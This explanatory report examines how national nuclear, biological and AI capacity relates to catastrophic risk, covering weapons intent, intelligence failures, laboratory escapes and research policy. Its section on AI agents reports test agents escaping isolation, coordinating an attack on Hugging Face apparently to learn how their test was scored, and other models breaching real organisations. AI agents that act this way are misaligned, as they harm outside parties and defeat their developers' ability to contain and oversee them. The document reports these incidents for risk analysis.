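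Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found possible weaknesses in its medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and government cybersecurity. They did not try to calculate an overall score in this first exercise. They found it difficult to judge whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no defined standard of resilience and no comparable scores for other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use.

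"National Nuclear, Biological and AI Capacity as a Source of Global Catastrophic Risk" relies partly on the Global Health Security Index for biological risks, so its framework may repeat that index's mistakes, such as giving the United States the top score just before COVID-19. The paper also leaves out the risk that developers lose control of an AI system, because nobody has yet defined that risk well enough to measure how prepared a country is for it.

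## Inferring intent

A country's laboratories, centrifuges and chips show what it could do, but other governments have to infer what its leaders mean to do with them. Whitlark and Mehta doubt that outsiders can ever be certain. Leaders change their minds, and they often have good reasons to mislead.

### Four meanings of intent

Officials use the word "intent" for at least four things. A leader may wish for a weapon without any plan to get one. A government may hedge, keeping the option open. It may decide to build. Once it has a weapon, it may be ready to use it only in some circumstances. A wish alone is not really intent, since nobody has decided or planned anything, but intelligence reports often call it that.

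A government can build a weapon without much readiness to use it. South Africa planned to reveal its six nuclear weapons in a crisis so that Western governments would step in to help. Misjudging a government's readiness to use its weapons could be the most dangerous mistake. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, by the Global Challenges Foundation's count. The Foundation warns that the war might have turned nuclear if Russia had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

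### Hedging as a policy

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang argues that hedging is a strategy with its own methods and aims, rather than a sign that a country is undecided and has no policy. He describes six strategies, three for countries actively building a weapon and three for hedgers.

Some countries sprint, building openly and as fast as they can, as the Soviet Union and China did. Others hide, trying to finish a weapon before anyone notices. South Africa managed this, but Iraq and Syria did not. In "sheltered pursuit", a country builds while a powerful friend protects it or tolerates its program. Tacit American support helped Israel finish its first weapons in the 1960s.

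The hedgers differ in how far they go and why. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", which have the technology but have not turned it into weapons. Japan and Germany are "insurance hedgers", which worry that the United States might abandon them. "Hard hedgers" such as Sweden and Switzerland were less close to the United States but also decided against a weapon.

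Narang explains these choices with a series of yes-or-no questions. As NDU Press (2024) summarises them, they cover the threats a country faces, its defence treaties, agreement among its politicians, its vulnerability to attack and whether a superpower protects it. NDU Press starts the series with a country that has already decided to develop nuclear weapons. That cannot be right for hedgers, who have not decided to build them, as the Arms Control Association's review, *Seeking the Bomb*, makes clear. If Narang is right, the best early warning about an insurance hedger may come from its alliance rather than its enrichment plant.

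Hedging also brings benefits before any weapon exists. Whitlark and Mehta note that during the Cold War, West Germany used its latent capacity to bargain hard with the United States over the terms for forgoing nuclear weapons. A state that hedges within the Non-Proliferation Treaty can avoid most of the sanctions and attacks that a secret weapons programme invites.

Purely civilian latency seems unusual. Of the 32 latent countries in Whitlark and Mehta's count, ten obtained nuclear weapons and another 17 had a weapons programme at some point. Only Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain never had one, and Spain is doubtful because Franco's government had scientists study a bomb in the 1960s. But the count covers more than 70 years, and many of the programmes ended decades ago. This history is a good reason to ask about a latent country's motives, but it does not show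 that such a country probably has a weapons programme today.

### Clues and their innocent explanations

Analysts look for signs that a government has gone beyond hedging. Each of the usual signs has a plausible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it causes suspicion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Military control** | Armed forces usually run weapons programmes | They also run hospitals and vaccine research, and Brazil's navy developed centrifuges to fuel submarines |
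| **Secrecy** | The government may be hiding banned work | It may be protecting trade secrets, or guarding a site against sabotage |
| **Work with no civilian rationale** | A weapon may be the only practical use | Leaders may want prestige, a bargaining chip or fuel for a reactor they never build |
| **Procurement** | The parts suit a weapons programme | Ordinary industry uses many of the same parts, and sanctions push lawful buyers towards middlemen |
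| **Leaders' statements** | A leader may be announcing a real plan | Leaders bluff enemies and play to voters |
| **Threats faced** | A frightened country has a motive | Most threatened countries rely on allies or conventional forces |

Work with no civilian rationale is usually the most informative of these. In May 2026 the US State Department said that Iran was expanding nuclear activities with no credible civilian justification, according to Asia Today's *US regrets failure to adopt NPT review conference agreement* (2026). Iran's 60 per cent uranium is hard to explain as reactor fuel. But Iran began making it in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant and during talks on reviving the 2015 deal, so the uranium could have been a bargaining chip. It is good evidence that Iran wanted more than electricity, but much weaker evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

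### How much a clue should change an estimate

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why suspicious behaviour can be weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a country has a hidden weapon, and the country then obstructs inspectors. The analyst believes that a country with a hidden weapon would do this with probability 0.9, and a country without one with probability 0.6, perhaps from pride or fear of spies. The table applies these invented numbers to 100 imaginary countries.

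| | Obstructs inspectors | Cooperates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden weapon** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| **No hidden weapon** | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| **Total** | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 countries that obstruct inspectors, 27 have a weapon. The analyst's new estimate is therefore:

(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 0.39

Obstruction raises the probability that a country has a weapon only from 0.30 to 0.39, because countries without one often obstruct inspectors too. Cooperation would be more informative, lowering the probability to about 0.10, because only three of the 31 cooperating countries have a weapon.

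More clues of the same quality help only if they are independent. Three independent clues as strong as this one would raise the probability to 0.59. But obstruction, missing records and nervous scientists might all result from one dictator's secrecy. If so, an analyst who counts them separately is counting the same fact three times.

Evidence is stronger if an innocent country would hardly ever produce it. One example is records of tests on parts that only a nuclear weapon needs. Suppose investigators would find such records in half of the countries with a hidden weapon, but in only 2 per cent of the others, perhaps because someone forged them. Finding the records would then raise the probability of a hidden weapon from 0.30 to 0.91. In biology, comparable evidence might include tests of devices for spreading an agent, or military training in its use. An order from the leadership to build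 a weapon would be stronger still, but outsiders rarely see one.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem with Iraq, and they started out far more suspicious than the analyst in the example. The country had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and inspectors had discovered its hidden nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq then obstructed inspections for years, and UN weapons inspectors had been out of the country since 1998.

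In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. One dispute was over aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while Department of Energy specialists thought they were probably for something else. The tubes were ambiguous, as procurement clues typically are, because Iraq also used similar ones in ordinary artillery rockets.

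Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He said the evidence indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for rockets, and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic.

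Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, was more cautious. His teams had found no stockpiles, but Iraq could not account for some of the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made. Blix warned the Security Council not to assume that these still existed, but he could not rule it out.

The inspections were better evidence than Iraq's past obstruction. If inspectors in the invented example had an even chance of finding a hidden weapon, finding nothing would lower the probability that there was one from 0.39 to 0.24. Someone who began at 0.80 would rise to 0.86 after the obstruction and fall only to 0.75 after the search found nothing. Something similar may have happened in Washington, where many officials were so sure Iraq had weapons that they took an empty site as a sign that the weapons were well hidden.

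The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year. The team found a few old chemical shells but no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed many weapons secretly and kept poor records, so it struggled to prove that they were gone and was likely to look as if it still had them.

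The Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to recover these weapons once sanctions ended, but it found no formal written plan. The agencies had mistaken this wish, and perhaps a loose effort to keep the option open, for an active programme. The Group also argued that he deliberately kept his position ambiguous, because he needed to satisfy the inspectors to get sanctions lifted but did not want Iran to know how weak Iraq was.

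This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on interviews with Saddam and his officials in captivity, when they had reasons to make their past decisions look clever. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), based partly on Iraqi records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation that involves less calculation. Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past deception would bring more punishment, and they struggled to make their subordinates cooperate with inspectors. Both explanations may be partly true. Under either one, Iraq would probably have obstructed inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide, a possibility the American agencies had underestimated.

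### American judgments on Iran

Two years after the invasion of Iraq, the same agencies said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged instead, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

Much of the argument that followed was about the meaning of "programme". In a footnote, the agencies explained that they meant weapon design and secret work on uranium, not the declared enrichment that Iran was continuing at Natanz. They also thought, with somewhat less confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon, but many people took the headline to mean that it had lost interest.

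According to press reports at the time, the new evidence included Iranian military officials' private complaints about the halt. This is much better evidence than secrecy or procurement, because officials would have had little reason to complain if the work had continued. Iran could have staged the complaints to mislead foreign spies, and American officials reportedly checked for this before accepting them. The IAEA's investigation later supported the main conclusion, finding in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, with some scattered work afterwards but no credible sign of any after 2009.

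The disagreement returned in 2025. In March Tulsi Gabbard told Congress that US agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. A few days later Rafael Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. President Trump said Gabbard was wrong.

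Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This was a claim about capacity, so it did not contradict her testimony about Khamenei's decision. The Israeli claim may not have contradicted her testimony either. In February 2025 The New York Times had reported American intelligence that Iranian scientists were exploring a faster, cruder route to a bomb. They could have done this to save time later, without an order to build one. Israel did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to tell whether Iran had gone further, so the American judgment fits the public record better.

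### Accusations about biological weapons

Claims about biological weapons are even harder to check because much of the work is dual-use. In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological weapons programmes and raised lesser concerns about China and Iran. That was still the latest such report in February 2026, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

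| Country | American finding | Main evidence in the public report | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Renovation of a former Soviet weapons laboratory; incomplete declarations; laws against disclosing the Soviet programme | Denies it |
| **North Korea** | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Ability to make and alter microbes; no declaration since 1990 | Denies it |
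| **China** | Past activities raise concerns; unclear whether it eliminated its old programme | Military research on toxins; two alleged former weapons sites missing from its declarations | Says it complies with the BWC |
| **Iran** | Has not abandoned its intention to research weapons | Toxin research and flexible production; incomplete declarations | Denies seeking such weapons; has reported only defensive studies |

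The State Department says it may provide more information at a higher level of classification, so the secret evidence could be much stronger. The public evidence that Russia inherited the Soviet programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992, is stronger than the evidence that the programme continues. The State Department points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. A government modernising its defences against disease might renovate the same buildings. Russia could do much to ease suspicion by opening them to visitors.

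Most of the published evidence on North Korea concerns capacity. The State Department describes the country's ability to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR and thinks it could probably spread biological agents with sprayers. In 2015, after an American researcher suggested that a new institute in Pyongyang could make anthrax, North Korea replied that the institute made pesticides and invited the whole US Congress to visit. The invitation was hardly serious, but the institute could plausibly have made pesticides, because some contain bacteria related to anthrax.

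The finding on Iran mixes several meanings of intent. The State Department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, and that it could turn legitimate work towards weapons if its leaders asked. Yet it does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to maintain this flexibility. Without such an order, that flexibility may be only the latent capacity of any country with a good pharmaceutical industry. The State Department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a country's leadership has approved.

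Missing declarations are a particularly weak clue to intent. BWC members promise to report on their relevant laboratories and activities each year, but only a little over 110 of the 186 members did so in 2024. A false declaration would be more revealing. If the State Department is right that China once had biological weapons sites in Beijing and Lingbao, China's reports have left out an important part of its history, although that omission is little evidence of its plans today.

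Russia's spokeswoman Maria Zakharova dismissed an earlier edition of the American report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia has itself accused US-funded laboratories in Ukraine of doing military biological work, which Ukraine denies.

In June 2026 the Russian general Alexei Rtishchev said that documents from Gabbard's office supported this claim. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), he said the documents showed that American officials had concealed information, and included a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. His account includes no evidence specific to weapons, such as a device for spreading an agent or a military plan to use one. Public health laboratories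 also study dangerous diseases, and officials may hide a programme because it is embarrassing.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, later said that the failure of the United States and Ukraine to answer Russia's questions showed they could not dispute its facts, according to Kommersant's *Russia has received no answers from the US and Ukraine on biolabs* (2026). This repeats the obstruction argument, but a government with nothing to hide might also refuse to answer an accuser it regards as dishonest, especially one that has invaded it. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about such a violation, and in November the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry.

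### What intent means for AI

In its finding on China, the State Department adds that the country can probably use public AI tools in work relevant to biological weapons. Almost any country with competent biologists could do the same, so the statement is nearly useless as evidence of intent.

The decision to build AI is usually public. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan called for American dominance. Companies announce their goals to attract investors and staff. No treaty bans advanced models in general, so developers have little reason to hide that their models exist. Nor does a government need to hedge in the nuclear sense, because it can build the most capable system it can afford and decide later how to use it.

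The uncertainty is mostly about how a model will be used, which its developers may not be able to foresee. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's open models for military purposes. Meta's terms prohibited this, so its intentions were a poor guide to how others would use the model.

Promises about use are also easy to change. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in February 2025. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful statement of intent, but neither country gave the other a way to check it.

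How a government uses a model after training would be more specific evidence of its intent. Analysts could look for a military unit that tests the model against another country's power grid, or orders that let the model select targets without human approval. These signs can have a defensive explanation, since a country may rehearse an attack to learn how to stop one, but they are still more informative than the size of a data centre or a promise to lead the world in AI.

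## Accidents in research programmes

A laboratory accident can harm other countries whatever the laboratory's government intends, so evidence about intent does little to predict one. The risk depends on how much hazardous work goes on, how likely that work is to let something escape, and how likely an escape is to spread. Suppose N is the number of laboratory-years of work (ten laboratories working for ten years make 100), p is the chance of an escape in one laboratory-year, and q is the chance that an escape starts a large outbreak. The expected number of large outbreaks is then:

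N × p × q

Greater capacity usually means a larger N, but good management lowers p, and q is close to zero for some microbes. Anthrax, for instance, hardly ever spreads from person to person.

### Escapes on the record

The best-documented escapes involve SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people before health officials stopped the outbreak in July 2003. Within ten months it had escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, it infected a student who was working on a different virus and did not know that the samples were contaminated with SARS. In Taiwan, it infected a researcher, who flew to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill. Neither person infected anyone else.

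In Beijing, two researchers at the national virology institute caught SARS separately in early 2004. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Health officials quarantined hundreds of contacts and stopped the outbreak at nine cases. Nobody seriously disputes these escapes. They show that competent institutes can lose control of a virus they know is dangerous, and that a fast response can keep q low. SARS was unusually easy to contain because people mostly passed it on after they were visibly ill, whereas influenza often spreads earlier.

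The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk was deadlier but could not spread in this way. People in the Soviet city began dying in April 1979, and officials blamed contaminated meat for the deaths, which numbered at least 66. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The source is no longer in serious doubt, but what went wrong inside the laboratory is less certain, partly because the KGB confiscated hospital records.

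Before COVID-19, only one suspected escape had spread worldwide. In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China, 20 years after that subtype had died out in people. It mostly affected people too young to have been exposed to the subtype before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. An influenza virus that had circulated in people for 27 years would have changed far more, so somebody had almost certainly kept this one in a freezer.

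How the virus got out is much less clear. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats the escape as an accidental release during laboratory work. The other main possibility is a trial of a live vaccine, which contains weakened virus. Many of the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, as viruses in such vaccines often are. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* adds that experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in April 1976 urged extreme caution over live H1N1 vaccines because several researchers were planning to test them.

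Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and thought a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* regards the theories as unconfirmed. There is strong evidence that people caused the outbreak, but not that they did so through an ordinary laboratory leak. If doctors gave the virus to volunteers on purpose in a trial, better containment would not have stopped it.

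### Two cases that remain open

COVID-19 killed an estimated 20 million people, according to the WHO figure in Space Daily's *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*. The WHO says nobody can yet be certain how the pandemic began. Its advisory group lists four hypotheses, which include spread from animals and a laboratory accident. ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026) reports that China has not supplied details the WHO requested about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

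In early 2026, 23 of the group's 27 members wrote in *Nature* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The virologist Wain-Hobson objects in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins* that it is premature to lean either way while so much information is missing. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) instead attributes the pandemic to a laboratory in Wuhan, which China denies. In February 2026 the WHO said that the US had not shared any intelligence to support its claim. An analyst estimating the risk of accidents should neither count COVID-19 as a laboratory escape nor rule out that it was one.

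A much smaller case in Russia shows how an investigation can stall. On 2 October 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. The WHO learned of her death from the media. Its *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) reported that Russia had found no plague or other high-threat microbe in her or her contacts, none of whom became ill. According to CBS News' *Russia plays down plague fears and denies lab accident* (2026), Russian officials denied early reports of a laboratory accident. But they gave no diagnosis.

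The WHO, which cannot compel governments to provide evidence, asked Russia five times for more information, but Russia only repeated its public explanation, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by the Ukrainian outlet UNN in *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*. The investigation also found that inspectors had warned the institute about safety problems for years. This doesn't establish that she caught anything at work. The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) explains that some former Soviet plague laboratories have improved since the Cold War, but Russia's are so closed that outsiders can hardly judge them.

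### How likely a laboratory pandemic is

Past escapes mostly involved microbes that already existed in nature. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus able to pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used the experiment by one of these teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, to show how much skill a published paper leaves out.

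Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated the risk of such research in 2014. They started with American level 3 laboratories licensed to handle dangerous microbes. These had reported four infections among their workers in about 2,044 laboratory-years, which makes p about 0.2 per cent. For q, they took a range of 5 to 60 per cent from models of how an infection with a new, transmissible influenza virus might spread. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year:

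0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 800

Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory accident would start an influenza pandemic at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. A severe pandemic might kill tens of millions of people or more than a billion, so they calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Almost all laboratory-years would cause no deaths, and the average reflects the rare ones in which a pandemic began.

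The risk also accumulates across laboratories and years. If each laboratory had a 0.2 per cent chance of a worker becoming infected each year, ten laboratories working for a decade would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one infected worker, and very roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic much less often than once in 33 billion years. The highest rate in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is tens of millions of times higher.

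| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratories** | American level 3 laboratories in general | His own, which takes extra precautions |
| **Past infections** | Four, used as an average for all microbes | None of the four involved a virus, so the average is too high |
| **Precautions** | Past infections already reflect them | Vaccines, protective equipment, drugs and isolation each cut the risk further |
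| **The virus** | Able to spread among people | Spreads between ferrets, but perhaps not between people |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Most of the gap comes from the precautions. If each of several safeguards rarely fails, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together is tiny. But one mistake can defeat them all at once. In 2005 a company that supplies samples for checking laboratories' accuracy accidentally sent an H2N2 influenza virus to laboratories in 18 countries, whose staff had no reason to take special care with it. H2N2 had not circulated in people since 1968, so younger people had no immunity. Vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets in one laboratory do not protect against this kind of error, and the chance that Fouchier's calculation omits something is far greater than one in 33 billion.

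Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. It rests on only four infections, so even allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Fouchier is also right that his precautions should make his laboratory safer than average, and nobody knows whether his virus could spread among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a reasonable guide to the risk at an ordinary level 3 laboratory working on a virus that can spread among people. The risk at Fouchier's laboratory was probably lower, but nobody can calculate with any confidence how much lower.

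Even a small risk needs a benefit to justify it. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that such experiments are acceptable only if safer methods cannot provide the same benefits. It takes this test from the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote to protect people in medical experiments. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a review of the ethics, notes that Lipsitch and his co-authors extend the test to people outside the experiment. This seems fair, since people in other countries never agreed to take part and would share the danger.

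### Limits on the most hazardous research

The first limit was a voluntary 60-day pause in work on making bird flu more transmissible among mammals, which Fouchier and 38 other influenza researchers agreed to in January 2012. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The US government paused new funding for similar work on several viruses in October 2014, and lifted the pause in December 2017 once it had a system for reviewing proposals, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) argued in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that the government should publish these reviews in advance and seek common rules with other countries.

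In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese site Huxiu (*Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial*, 2026). In July 2026 the government replaced its earlier rules with the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026). The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one.

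If a project only has the potential for such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". It doesn't ban purely computational work, including work with AI, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new government group will watch developments in this area.

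The line between research the policy bans and research it sends for review is hard to find, because it depends on whether an outcome is a "substantial risk" or only has a "non-trivial likelihood". A footnote also tells officials to weigh medical benefits against the harms. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in an article Huxiu republished from another Chinese outlet that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other specialists fear it will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, and prefers case-by-case review to a list because nobody could foresee every danger. That is a good argument for the review body, but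 researchers also need to know in advance which experiments the government will not fund.

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to publish guidance. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the main American funder of medical research, keeps projects already flagged paused until NIH's own requirements are ready.

The largest gap is private research. A laboratory that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the policy, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that closing this gap would require legislation. Some other countries regulate the work itself. Canada licenses laboratories that handle dangerous human pathogens, whether their funding is public or private, and China's 2021 biosecurity law requires official approval for experiments on highly dangerous microbes. An American funding ban will reduce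 N within federally funded research, but some of the work may move to private laboratories or abroad.

NIH's biosafety rules currently cover work with engineered genetic material. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards, including natural microbes that cause disease. Laboratories would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, according to NIH's August comparison of the current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). Analysts could use those reports, and a record of how much work the laboratories did, to estimate p from far more than four infections.

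The July policy also bans funding for creating mirror organisms. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would be a microbe built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and have few natural enemies. They urged researchers not to make such bacteria and funders not to pay for attempts to do so.

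By September 2026 no government had passed a law banning mirror organisms, according to the article on Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban would be premature. One worry is that a ban would also hold back research on individual mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The American wording covers only organisms, so it appears that it would not restrict that research. A narrow ban like this makes sense now, while few careers or companies depend on the work. If the warning is right, nobody could safely measure p or q by experiment.

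### AI agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

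Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

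Like the SARS researchers, these companies were studying a danger partly to control it, and the victims had no part in the work. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies are American, but if the victim had been an electricity company in a rival country, that country's government might have spent those four days believing that the United States had attacked it. In September, the United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which could help in such a case, but only once the developer knew that its own system had caused the attack.

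These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can harm outsiders without anyone ordering it, but much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. They can't be used to estimate p, because that would require knowing how many similar tests went without incident, and because each new model may behave differently. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would probably have to reach systems on which many lives depend, do serious damage there, and continue after its developer tried to stop it. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it traced the attack to them, and later paused some of its training for two weeks. It could do this because it controlled the models, but it would not control copies run by someone else who had copied the weights.

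## Does greater capacity mean greater catastrophic risk?

Besides causing accidents, greater national capacity may raise the risk of a global catastrophe through weapons and war. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Greater capacity makes a dangerous weapon quicker or cheaper to get.
2. When a weapon is easier to get, governments are more likely to acquire one, or to fight over it.
3. The resulting harm can be global.
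4. The protection that the same capacity provides does not cancel the added risk.

Nuclear capacity clearly saves time. Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports that countries took about ten years on average to produce significant quantities of fissile material. Of the 18 that tried to develop centrifuges, only seven succeeded. In biology, most of the time saved comes from experienced teams, and in AI it comes from large stocks of chips or freely available models.

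### Whether technology leads to weapons programmes

Jo and Gartzke built their index partly to answer this question, and found that countries with more of the relevant technology were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann similarly found that countries that received help under agreements to share civilian nuclear technology were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that civilian projects supply equipment and trained people, so leaders expect a bomb to cost less.

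In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or obtain nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that these programmes add technical ability, but he thinks they also have political effects that hinder proliferation. Foreign governments watch these countries more closely, so they are more likely to detect a secret weapons project. A country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

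These findings conflict less than they seem to, because sharing agreements can cover research reactors and training as well as power reactors, which come without any means of extracting plutonium.

All of this evidence is harder to interpret because of selection effects, which arise when the cases being compared already differ in some way that affects the result. Governments do not acquire enrichment plants at random; by Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, 22 of the 31 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants did so at least partly for military purposes.

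In a review of Fuhrmann's later book, Lodgaard reports that of the 20 countries that became able to make enough fissile material for a bomb, 10 built nuclear weapons and 10 never did. This split could arise even if the technology had no effect on the decision to arm, because countries that already want a bomb build the plants they need to make one. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 decide to get a bomb and build plants for it, and 10 others build plants only to make reactor fuel. Half of the countries with plants would then have weapons programmes, and none of the others would, even if having a plant had not led any country to seek a bomb.

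Selection can also hide a policy's success. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking regimes have sought nuclear weapons, because the threat of American sanctions deterred others. The United States therefore imposed sanctions on the governments least likely to give in, and the sanctions seemed to fail. If he is right, the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weak partly because of that threat, and the same reactors could pose a greater risk if governments stopped believing in it.

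Enrichment and reprocessing plants probably make a country somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme once it feels threatened, because its leaders can expect results sooner. Power reactors alone seem to make much less difference. The size of both effects remains uncertain because researchers cannot fully separate the influence of the technology from the existing intentions of the countries that acquired it.

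### Whether latent countries face fewer attacks

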